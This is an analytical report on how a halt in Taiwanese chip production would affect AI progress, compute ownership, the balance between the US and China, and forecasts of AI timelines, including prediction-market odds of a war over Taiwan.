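A reasonable estimate is therefore that a one-year halt would delay AI progress by four to ten months. The lower end assumes that AI continues to do much of the research, and the upper end that compute limits almost all progress. The delay could be less than four months if software-only acceleration began during the halt.

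### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the files that contain a trained model). Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei said the company could extend the delay if its progress on safety and security was not good enough by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

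The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay of a training run, from November to January, would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, explains that Anthropic's research and development continues during the delay, and that the company can still use its chips for experiments and other work. The January run can use methods that researchers find in those six weeks, and it may also have more chips than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

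According to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because a six-week pause could make Anthropic lose its lead over a competitor while hardly changing when the industry reaches a given level of ability.

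The AI Futures Project expects a larger effect from making developers wait before they use each new model for AI research. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. If it kept the wait in place as AI took over more of the research, the group's model predicts a median delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research, and about four weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggested as a starting point for legislation, would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The effect is larger because waiting slows the feedback loop between better models and faster research, which a postponed training run leaves mostly intact.

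A loss of chips would slow research and training by leaving a developer with less compute for experiments, training runs and AI researchers, and less to sell to the customers who help pay for them. Anthropic can make up much of its postponed work in January with the chips it already planned to have. A developer that lost a year's deliveries could not catch up in the same way, because those chips would never have been made.

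In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's postponement delays progress by about 6% of the postponement's length. In the compute model, losing 90% of new chips delays progress by about 83% of the halt's length. The models differ in many ways, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is wide enough that a forecaster shouldn't use Anthropic's six weeks to estimate the effect of a chip shortage.

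A legal cap on the compute that companies may use for AI research is a closer comparison. Lifland prefers such caps to rules that block a model once its abilities pass a threshold, and Tadepalli thinks the evidence from Anthropic supports that preference. Both expect limits on research compute to slow AI progress considerably, even when AI does much of the research. A halt in chip production would be less targeted than a cap, because developers could protect their research by giving customers less compute.

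## Who would hold the remaining compute

Even if the world's supply of AI chips stopped growing, some developers could get more compute by taking it from others. Whether they succeeded would depend on who owned the installed chips, who could pay the most for them, and what governments allowed.

### Present owners and users

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, about three-quarters of that in its own TPUs, according to Epoch's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

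OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of how much compute five developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents (millions) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
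| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or 38% of the total if 16 million were running worldwide. Other cloud customers, advertising systems, search features and Chinese companies used much of the rest. Doubling the five's share to 76% would double their compute without any new chips. That increase would match about nine months of growth at the current worldwide rate.

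In practice the developers would get less, because Google and Meta earn much of their income from those other uses, and Chinese owners would be unlikely to give up their chips. The developers' share of the world's compute has probably also risen since 2025, which would leave less for them to take from others during a halt. OpenAI's compute quadrupled that year while the world's stock tripled, and Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to keep growing faster than the world total in 2026.

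The United States has received 72% of AI compute since 2022 and China about 10%, including chips it makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Yam News, citing the same research, reports that the US share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are less powerful.

These shares come largely from customs records, which are a good guide because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute.

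### Who got memory in 2025 and 2026

The memory shortage that began in 2025 is the best recent evidence of who gets scarce parts. When manufacturers moved production to high-bandwidth memory for AI customers, they gave up roughly three gigabytes of ordinary memory for every gigabyte they gained, because high-bandwidth memory takes up about three times as much wafer area per gigabyte.

Reuters reported in November 2025 that Samsung had raised some server-memory prices by up to 60% since September. By then the largest buyers had secured supplies. SK Hynix said in October that customers had taken its whole output for 2026, and OpenAI signed preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix for up to 900,000 memory wafers a month.

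Some buyers also paid early. In 2023, Nvidia reportedly paid SK Hynix and Micron more than $1 billion in advance for high-bandwidth memory. In early 2026, the storage-chip maker SanDisk reportedly asked customers to prepay for several years of supply.

Consumers were among the first to lose out. In December 2025, Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to them under its Crucial brand so that it could supply larger customers. Even Apple later ran short of memory. TechSpot's *Tsmc articles* describes $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors waiting at TSMC because Apple and its assemblers did not have enough, although people involved still expected to meet initial demand for the new phones.

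Export controls, as well as money, limited what some buyers could get. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, built one version of its newest chip with slower memory, probably because it could not get enough of the faster kind, according to Epoch AI.

This shortage came from growing demand, and one caused by lost production would differ in two ways. First, total output kept rising in 2025 and 2026, so AI companies could expand despite the shortage. Second, high prices gave suppliers the money and a reason to build, whereas after a disaster TSMC would have to rebuild with hardly any sales. Stratechery blames the shortage of AI processors on TSMC's investment, which was roughly flat from 2021 to 2024, and even with high prices, the spending TSMC began in 2026 will add little capacity before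 2028.

Second, the contracts and prepayments that protected buyers from other buyers would not protect them from the loss of the factory. A customer that had paid TSMC in advance might get its money back, but not its chips, and the companies with the largest orders would lose the most. They would then have to compete for Samsung's and Intel's lines, where a quick buyer could secure the spare capacity before its rivals, as Nokia did to Ericsson in 2000. Governments might instead decide who gets that capacity. The American government, for instance, can use the Defense Production Act to put its own orders ahead of other customers'.

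### Owners, renters and borrowers

A halt in chip production should strengthen companies that already own many chips, because no newcomer could buy as many. Chip rental prices, already up by about 30% in early 2026, would rise further. Google looks best placed, since it owns its chips, runs a leading AI lab and can move compute from cloud customers to its own researchers as contracts expire.

OpenAI and Anthropic would be more exposed. Long rental contracts would protect them for a while, but if Anthropic's rents rose by half as contracts came up for renewal, its quarterly bill, now almost $10 billion, would rise by up to $5 billion for the same chips. The companies that rent chips to Anthropic might also prefer to keep them for their own use. So far they have often rented to competitors. SpaceX, for example, leases some of its capacity to both Anthropic and Google. But these companies have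 been expecting more chips next year, and might be less willing to rent to competitors if none were coming.

Companies that depend on borrowing could fail even as their existing chips became more valuable. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year from its installed chips and has borrowed $10 billion at 10% for a new data centre, but the chips for it never arrive. If rents rise by 50%, the old chips bring in an extra $500 million a year, which covers only half of the $1 billion annual interest on the loan. A competitor with the same chips and no unfinished data centre would keep the extra rent.

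Some AI companies have used data centres and chips as collateral for loans, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. A shortage would also make loans secured on working chips safer and loans for unfinished sites much riskier. Nvidia would lose most of its sales. Its four or five largest customers account for half of its data-centre sales, according to Epoch AI. If a cloud company went bankrupt, its chips would keep running under a new owner, most likely one of the few companies with enough cash to buy them. Bankruptcies would therefore tend to concentrate ownership further.

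Efficient models could work against that concentration. If a task costs $10 of compute on a large model and $1 on a small one, a customer saves $9 by using the small one. If rental prices for compute double, the saving rises to $18. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that in 2026 cheaper Chinese models, which anyone can download, were already attracting companies worried about the cost of AI. After a halt, developers with little compute could keep more of the market by making small models good enough for ordinary work. But the large labs could also shrink their models, and they would have more compute left over for research.

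The memory shortage supports the idea that rich, early buyers would have an advantage. The other claims in this section are inferences, because nobody has seen a large AI company operate for a year without new chips. Ownership of compute would probably change slowly at first, while a few leading labs and the companies that rent them computing capacity took over a growing share of its use.

### Huawei, SMIC and American export controls

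Chinese developers would face the same halt with a smaller stock but their own chip factories. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100 equivalents of compute, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from its AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

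Part of that output depends on foreign components. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, much of it from stockpiles that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. About 430,000 of the 2026 chips use stockpiled or smuggled memory, and another 80,000 use more recently smuggled memory. The other 990,000 probably use Chinese memory. Each has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they equal roughly 500,000 H100s, which is a better estimate of what China could make on its own.

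SMIC, China's leading foundry, makes Huawei's processors without EUV machines, which export controls prevent it from buying. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half the 224 million of TSMC's process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC to remain at the equivalent of 5 nanometres or worse until at least the end of the decade. Memory is the tighter limit for now. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

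On 13 January 2026, the US Commerce Department began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, according to IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), a think-tank memo. In May it approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing held back approval for large imports. An H200 performs as many operations per second as an H100, so these chips equal about two-thirds of Huawei's output for the year in computing power. If a war began while they were still there, Beijing could bring them into the mainland.

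In November the Commerce Department's export-control bureau issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from getting round US restrictions by renting compute from data centres in third countries (BIS (2026)). Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the site will provide "significant" compute to companies based in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). The threshold for "significant" compute is roughly 760 H100s. Sites already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

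Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much such controls matter. It compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement and an end to H200 sales would raise the American advantage in 2027 from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending mostly on how fast China expanded its own chip production. Under a looser policy, it would fall to between 3 and 5. All these scenarios assume that Taiwan keeps producing.

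### Which country a war over Taiwan would hurt more

The table shows roughly what each country would have if Taiwan's output disappeared at the end of 2026. Each stock is the American or Chinese share multiplied by the roughly 50 million H100 equivalents that companies will have sold by then.

| | United States | China | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute, H100 equivalents | About 36 million | About 5 million | Projected from sales and customs records |
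| Possible yearly output of processors from domestic fabs, H100 equivalents | About 5 million from half of one Arizona fab | 0.5–0.9 million | Rough calculation for Arizona; Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei |
| High-bandwidth memory | Micron, plus South Korea if shipping continues | Small but growing domestic supply | Current production is known; wartime access is a guess |
| Advanced packaging | Little until 2028, apart from Intel | Domestic, with uncertain quality | Company plans and analysts' estimates |
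| Foreign compute | Mostly unaffected | Loses rented chips and most smuggling | Reasoning about a war |

Based on the existing stock of chips, the United States would have about 7 times as much compute as China on the first day of a halt. Rhodium Group estimates that strict controls would double that ratio, which implies that Chinese firms would otherwise get about half their compute in 2027 through routes that the controls would close. A war might also widen the US lead, because it would close most of the same routes. The immediate effect would be smaller than a doubling, since chips already in China would stay there.

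China's main advantage would be that it could keep making chips. If Nvidia lost 90% of its 2026 output, it would make 2.3 million H100 equivalents a year, and Huawei's 880,000 would equal more than a third of Nvidia's output instead of 4%. If nobody outside Taiwan could package Nvidia's processors, Huawei might become the world's largest producer of new AI chips. The essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that stopping Chinese production would be hard without bombing the fabs.

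That advantage would change the total only slowly. With no new American chips and Chinese production at 880,000 a year, the ratio would fall only from about 7 to 6 in a year. Even if Huawei doubled its output every year, China would need more than five years to catch up, while destroyed Taiwanese fabs might be back at their old output in three to five. Huawei would also struggle to keep doubling its output, because SMIC relies on foreign machines and materials that the United States and its allies would try to cut off.

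TSMC's Arizona fabs could supply American AI developers with more chips than you would expect from their small share of the company's output. A wafer has room for about 60 dies of the size used in Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Each chip needs two dies, so a wafer yields 18 chips if 60% of the dies work. Half of the 20,000 wafers a month planned for the first Arizona fab could therefore make about 2.2 million Blackwells a year, or more than 5 million H100 equivalents. This is about six times Huawei's output in 2026.

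The estimate covers only bare processors. Epoch AI found that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, not processors, limited AI chip production in 2025, and both would be scarcer in a war. The most important unknown in the comparison is therefore probably whether the United States could package the processors made in Arizona, perhaps with Intel's help.

TSMC plans to spend $250 billion on ten plants in the United States, according to *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap* (Goldstein 2026). President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing business by 2029. The Council on Foreign Relations doubts that the plants will make a meaningful difference before the AI competition is decided, partly because of shortages of labour and water.

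American fabs also need Chinese supplies. China provides more than 5% of the equipment and materials that American chipmakers use and about 90% of the rare earths that chip manufacturing requires, according to Ruberry's *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). The American Enterprise Institute's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) calls self-sufficiency unrealistic and recommends reserves and approved second suppliers. Chipmakers found new sources of helium within months during the Gulf war, but they had never depended on one country for 90% of their helium, as they do for rare earths.

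Across the wider economy, though, Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States, based on tables of how industries buy from one another. The estimate covers cars, phones and machinery as well as AI, so it doesn't show which country's AI developers would fall further behind. It does affect how long each government could endure a shortage, and Martin and colleagues argue that the countries best able to withstand losing Taiwan's chips have the advantage in strategic competition.

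For the first year or two, the size of the existing compute stock would probably matter most, and the United States would keep its lead. A longer halt would favour whichever country built up production faster. China would start with working fabs and a complete, if inferior, supply chain. The United States would have better processors and better-equipped allies, but would need to build up its missing chip-packaging capacity.

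### If access to Taiwan's chips became part of a settlement

These comparisons assume that everyone loses Taiwan's output. If the fabs survived, China might gain access to them through a deal. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* suggests that the US could agree to loosen export controls, or even let China use TSMC's or ASML's technology, in return for an end to a blockade or war. A government that saw AI chips mainly as an export business might not think it was giving up much. The essay calls its discussion mostly speculation.

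Such a deal would not require an invasion. Doomberg, a newsletter, describes a scenario by the analyst Eyck Freymann in which China tightens a soft blockade in small steps until it has a stranglehold on Taiwan. No single step automatically breaks a supply chain, so the United States has to decide whether to escalate. Chips might keep flowing throughout while China gained influence over who received them.

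A settlement that divided new compute between the United States and China could change the balance far more than destroying the fabs would. At the current growth rate, the world would add about 75 million H100 equivalents in 2027. If the two countries split them evenly, the United States would finish the year with about 74 million and China with about 43 million, reducing the American lead from 7:1 to less than 2:1. An even split is an extreme assumption, but growth is so fast that even a much smaller Chinese share would narrow the gap more than Huawei could by itself.

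Beijing could not easily take everything, because TSMC's dependence on foreign suppliers and Korean memory would still give the United States and its allies leverage.

Stratechery argues that China should have access to TSMC before any crisis, because buying its own chips there would give it a reason not to attack the fabs. If only the United States had AI powerful enough to give it an unassailable military advantage, Stratechery reasons, China's best response would be to destroy TSMC. But Chinese regulators are considering a ban on using foreign foundries for advanced chips, and the Council on Foreign Relations argues that Xi Jinping wants Taiwan regardless of any economic benefit. If both points hold, selling chips to China would reduce the American lead without doing much to protect the fabs.

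## How forecasters have handled the risk

A forecast should weight the effects of losing Taiwan's chips by the chance of losing them. Published odds imply roughly a 5% to 10% chance of invasion each year, and a higher chance of a blockade. Most AI forecasts leave out this risk, and those that include it use methods that can give quite different results.

### Published odds of an invasion or blockade

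Three websites publish regularly updated odds. Metaculus combines the forecasts of its users, who compete for points. Polymarket users bet real money. A contract that costs 13 cents and pays $1 if an event happens implies a chance of about 13%. Manifold works similarly but uses play money.

The deadlines vary, so it helps to convert the odds into a hazard rate, the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. If the chance is the same every year, then

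h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

where h is the hazard rate, P is the published probability and T is the number of years left until the deadline.

| Event | Date of odds | Deadline | Probability | Implied hazard rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-scale invasion | July 2025 | End of 2029 | 30% | 8% | Metaculus |
| Full-scale invasion | July 2025 | End of 2034 | 41% | 5% | Metaculus |
| Full-scale invasion | November 2025 | End of 2027 | 10% | 5% | Metaculus |
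| Full-scale invasion | May 2026 | End of 2029 | 32% | 10% | Manifold |
| Offensive to take any inhabited part of Taiwan | July 2026 | End of 2027 | 13% | 9% | Polymarket, via Orrery |
| Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | End of 2029 | 40% | 12% | Metaculus |
| Full-scale blockade | November 2025 | End of 2034 | 70% | 12% | Metaculus |
| Air or sea blockade | December 2025 | June 2026 | 10% | 19% | Polymarket, via Benzinga |

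The Metaculus invasion figures come from *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (2022), a question by the user casens. Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* will take its result from the Metaculus question.

Expert surveys seldom give a probability that a forecaster can use. McKinney, of the US Air War College, cites a 2022 CSIS survey in which only 10% of leading experts thought an invasion of Taiwan "probable" this decade. That figure is the share of experts who held this view, not the chance of an invasion. The other 90% could each have put the chance at 30% and still not called an invasion probable.

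*Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) reports on a CSIS survey of 79 former American officials and China specialists in December 2025. Of those surveyed, 41% thought the risk of a war between the United States and China over Taiwan in the next three years was higher than a year earlier, and 24% thought it was lower. The answers show which way opinion was moving, but not how likely the experts thought a war was.

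An earlier survey by Lin, Hart and colleagues found that experts considered a quarantine or blockade more likely than an invasion over the next five years. Axios' *China is unable to invade Taiwan, most U.S. and Taiwanese experts say* (2024) reports that 26% of the American experts and 17% of the Taiwanese thought China would be able to invade effectively in that time.

Experts also disagree about how the purges of China's military leadership affect the risk of conflict. Improve the News' *Will There be a Military Crisis in the Taiwan Strait in 2026?* quotes the analyst Amanda Hsiao as saying in March 2026 that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years. Yet in the December survey, only 13% of experts thought the purges would prevent China from using significant force over the next two years.

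Predictions that give a date for a conflict over Taiwan have a poor record so far. The Swedish Institute of International Affairs' *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* lists several. In 2022 the American admiral Mike Gilday said the window for an invasion could open that year or the next, but no invasion happened in either year. The scholar Oriana Skylar Mastro put the chance of some use of force within five years at 100%, a period that ends in 2027.

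### Why the odds differ

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording. The Polymarket contract in Orrery's *Will China invade Taiwan by December 31, 2027?* pays out if China starts an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion" of Taiwan's territory, including any inhabited island. Taiwan governs Kinmen, a group of islands within sight of the Chinese coast. If China seized only Kinmen, the contract would pay out while TSMC's fabs kept running. A year-long blockade would stop most AI chips from leaving Taiwan, but it would not count as a full-scale invasion.

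None of these questions covers the event that matters most for AI, a long interruption in the supply of chips. To estimate its probability, a forecaster has to take the chance of each possible cause, discount it for cases that end quickly or leave production intact, and add up the results. If the chance of a blockade were 40% and one blockade in four lasted long enough to cause a serious shortage, blockades would add 10 percentage points to the total.

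The odds also change quickly. Metaculus's figure for an invasion by the end of 2027 fell from 20% in July 2025 to 10% in November, after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached trade agreements. According to Benzinga's *Will China Attack Taiwan In 2026?* (2025), Polymarket's odds of a blockade by June 2026 fell from 24% in mid-October to 10% at the end of December, even though China was holding live-fire drills near Taiwan at the time. The blockade did not happen, but that is only slight evidence that 10% was too high, since events with a 10% chance usually don't happen.

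### Why markets with distant deadlines are weak evidence

Betting on a distant event ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. On 29 July 2026, a bet that China would not invade Taiwan by the end of 2027 cost about 87 cents and would pay $1. A trader who put the chance of invasion at 8% would expect to get back 92 cents on average after 17 months, a return of about 4% a year. If government bonds paid the same, the trader would have no reason to bet, and the chance of invasion implied by the price could stay at 13% even if everyone thought it was 8%.

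The distortion grows with time. With nine years to wait and the same interest rate, the market price could reach 35% before a trader who put the chance of an invasion at 8% had a reason to bet against it. A platform can reduce the problem by paying interest on staked money. A smaller bias lowers the price instead, because someone betting on a major war may doubt that the winnings would be easy to collect, or worth much, if war came.

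The Polymarket contract may also have few traders. Its trading volume was only about $16,000 in the day before Orrery recorded the price. One confident trader could move the price in a market that small, at least for a while.

Metaculus avoids the interest problem because its users don't stake money. But a user who forecasts an event for 2034 won't get a final score until then, so good results on questions that end within months are limited evidence of skill on such a long-range question. The blockade forecast also came from only 90 people. The odds are still a reasonable starting point, but a forecaster should test any conclusion with a rate half as high and one twice as high.

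### Forecasts that leave the shock out

*AI 2027* considers a conflict over Taiwan only as a reaction to AI. In that scenario, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, Chinese leaders contemplate an invasion or a blockade because the United States has so much more compute. The essay also discusses another scenario, in which China blockades Taiwan as late as 2034 in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects. The essay argues that China could easily act sooner, for reasons unrelated to AI.

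AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the world's AI compute will reach the equivalent of 100 million H100s by December 2027. At its growth rate of 2.25 times a year, the total would be about 44 million at the end of 2026. If developers lost 90% of new chips during 2027, the total would reach only about 50 million by the end of that year.

A scenario's authors may leave out a war without thinking one is unlikely. Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at that level of detail, and that a specific story can be worth telling even if it is improbable. But a reader who treats the scenario's dates as a complete forecast would overlook the risk of war.

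The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that the group's forecasts are now conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, the forecasters had not agreed on whether to allow for non-technical delays, and some had explicitly left them out. The forecasts cover milestones such as the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 Kokotajlo expected the Automated Coder by mid-2028, and the update moved the group's dates slightly earlier.

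The update gives government intervention as an example of what the new condition excludes. It doesn't discuss a war over Taiwan, and none of the forecasters cites one as a reason for adjusting the model's results. Kokotajlo compares the model with how closely events have followed *AI 2027*, and Lifland allows for unknown errors and shortages of data. Their colleague Brendan Halstead lowers the model's 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%, partly because of "unknown unknowns". A war might be one of these, but he doesn't give it a separate probability.

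This choice is defensible, because a forecast of what is technically possible is easier to check and improve than one that also predicts Chinese foreign policy. But the resulting dates are earlier than a forecaster should expect after allowing for everything that could go wrong. The group's updated model can now estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development, so someone could also use it to simulate a sudden loss of chips.

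The group's other recent scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, includes a planned loss of compute. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, if the deal breaks down, any compute added since the deal began is destroyed, for instance through kill switches that the rival country controls.

Plan A is a recommendation, not a forecast. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the plan's authors give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Multiplying these gives about a 1% to 7% chance that a deal is made and then fails. The chance that anyone destroys the chips is lower still, because an agreement can be impaired without that happening.

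### Multiplying war into the forecast

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders explicitly included war in their forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* (2023). By transformative AGI they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable human work, including physical work, at low cost. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones had held, and multiplied the probabilities.

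The first five conditions concern technology and production:

- suitable algorithms (60%)
- a way for AI to learn faster than humans do (40%)
- operating costs below $25 an hour (16%)
- cheap, capable robots (60%)
- a huge expansion of chip and power production (46%)

Five of the ten conditions have a combined chance of just over 1%. The other five are avoiding derailment by regulation (70%), delays caused by AI (90%), wars (70%), pandemics (90%) and severe depressions (95%). Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%.

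Removing the risk of war would therefore raise the headline forecast only from 0.4% to about 0.6%. The risk would have a much larger effect on a higher forecast, since a 30% chance of derailment would lower a forecast of 80% to 56%.

Critics objected that the paper multiplies too many conditions together, which compounds small errors in the estimates. For example, ten conditions at 90% each give a combined probability of 35%, while ten at 80% give 11%. Some conditions may also be unnecessary, because a large success in one area can make up for a failure in another. AI that automated research, for instance, might later solve the problem of training robots. This second objection looks stronger now than in 2023, because AI already does part of the work of AI research.

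Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that their probabilities were conditional, so they had already allowed for success at one step making the next more likely. That makes the multiplication valid, but it doesn't show that anyone can estimate the eighth probability well, because doing so requires imagining a world in which seven uncertain events have already happened.

Another objection was that TSMC is not the only advanced foundry. Samsung announced 3-nanometre production before TSMC and made Nvidia's 2020 generation of gaming cards, although TSMC made that generation's data-centre chips. The authors answered that losing TSMC would delay transformative AI by a few years while Nvidia moved its production, but not make it impossible. They added that if Nvidia were already using most of Samsung's capacity as well as TSMC's by the 2030s, it would have little other capacity to switch to.

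Multiplying by 70% counts a derailment as a complete failure, but a delay of a few years causes a miss only if the milestone would otherwise have arrived shortly before 2043. In their answer on delays, they suggested that such a delay might have a 50–50 chance of causing a miss. On that reasoning, a 60% chance of war would give a 30% chance of derailment, and readers can easily confuse the two numbers.

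### Forecasts that assume a war

*Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* recommends that forecasters say when they have left out a conflict, estimate how likely it is, and make separate forecasts for a world in which it happens. Specialists on China can then estimate the chance of war while specialists on AI estimate what would follow. Forecasters do not have to redo the AI forecast if the odds of war change.

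Few forecasts of AI progress account for a sudden loss of chip production or computing capacity. *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline* describes one possible scenario, in which China invades Taiwan in late 2026 and the loss of TSMC's fabs slows AI progress, but it doesn't give a range of dates.

Manifold's *Would a China-Taiwan war shorten AI timelines?* gave 18% odds in December 2025, but only about 15 people had traded. The market cancels all bets if war never comes. If war does come, the result will depend on how a Metaculus forecast for artificial general intelligence changes, and that forecast could also move because of unrelated AI news. As one commenter points out, nobody will be able to observe what would have happened without the war.

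### Combining the two forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 50% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of 2030 without a shock and 20% with one, and puts the chance of a shock by then at 25%. The combined probability is

P = (1 − s) × P₀ + s × P₁ = 0.75 × 50% + 0.25 × 20% = 42.5%

where s is the chance of a shock, and P₀ and P₁ are the chances of reaching the milestone without and with one. Leaving the shock out would give 50%. Counting every shock as a failure would give 37.5%.

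The calculation treats a shock next month the same as one in December 2030, which would come too late to matter much. A hazard rate accounts for the timing. In this example, AI has a 16% chance of reaching the milestone in each year from 2027 without a shock, which gives 50% by the end of 2030. A shock has a 7% chance of starting in each year, or 25% over the four years. If a shock starts in a year before the one in which AI would have reached the milestone, it delays the milestone by one year in half of cases, two years in 30% and five years in 20%. The assumed delays cover both a halt of about a year and a war that destroys fabs.

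| | No shock | 7% a year, mixed delays | 7% a year, every delay five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached by end of 2030 | 50% | 47% | 46% |
| Reached by end of 2035 | 79% | 75% | 70% |
| Reached by end of 2040 | 91% | 89% | 85% |
| Median date | December 2030 | May 2031 | September 2031 |

With mixed delays, the median moves by only about four and a half months, because in most cases no shock comes before the milestone and many of the delays are short. Doubling the hazard rate to 14% would lower the 2030 figure to 45% and move the median by about nine months.

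The chance of a late arrival changes more in relative terms. The probability that AI still hasn't reached the milestone by the end of 2040 rises from 9% to 11% with mixed delays, and to 15% if every delay lasts five years, because a later milestone leaves more years for a shock to happen first. Someone planning for the most likely date could almost ignore the shock, but it matters for estimating how long the wait might be.

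The result for 2030 is higher than 42.5% because the two examples treat the effect of a shock differently. With mixed delays, AI has a 39% chance of reaching the milestone by 2030 if a shock occurs during the four years, since it sometimes reaches the milestone before the shock or recovers in time. The 20% figure would make sense if the forecaster meant an early, severe shock, but then the 25% should also cover only such shocks.

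Expected dates matter for the same reason. At 7% a year, the chance of a shock between December 2026 and mid-2028 is about 11%, compared with about 40% by the end of 2033. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* based its argument partly on some of the *AI 2027* forecasters having moved their median dates for superintelligence into the 2030s. The group's forecasts became shorter again during 2026, which makes a war less likely to come first, but the risk remains large for anyone who expects slower progress.

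### When AI progress raises the risk of conflict

Rapid AI progress might itself provoke a shock, although the examples so far have assumed that the chance of one is the same however fast AI advances. A Chinese government that expected the United States to gain a decisive advantage from AI could blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips, as China's leaders consider doing in *AI 2027*. In *An "Optimistic" 2027 Timeline*, China invades because it lacks the compute to keep up.

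Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a broader version of this danger in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect a state to sabotage a rival's AI project once it sees the project as a threat to its own security, and think the fear of sabotage could deter states from racing. Sabotage could range from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres, so it would destroy installed chips or make them unusable even if Taiwan's fabs kept running.

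Two versions of a simple example show how this affects the calculation. In both, fast and slow AI progress are equally likely, and the overall chance of a shock is 25%.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone by 2030 without a shock | 80% | 20% |
| Milestone by 2030 with a shock | 32% | 8% |
| Chance of a shock if unrelated to AI | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of a shock if AI progress provokes it | 40% | 10% |

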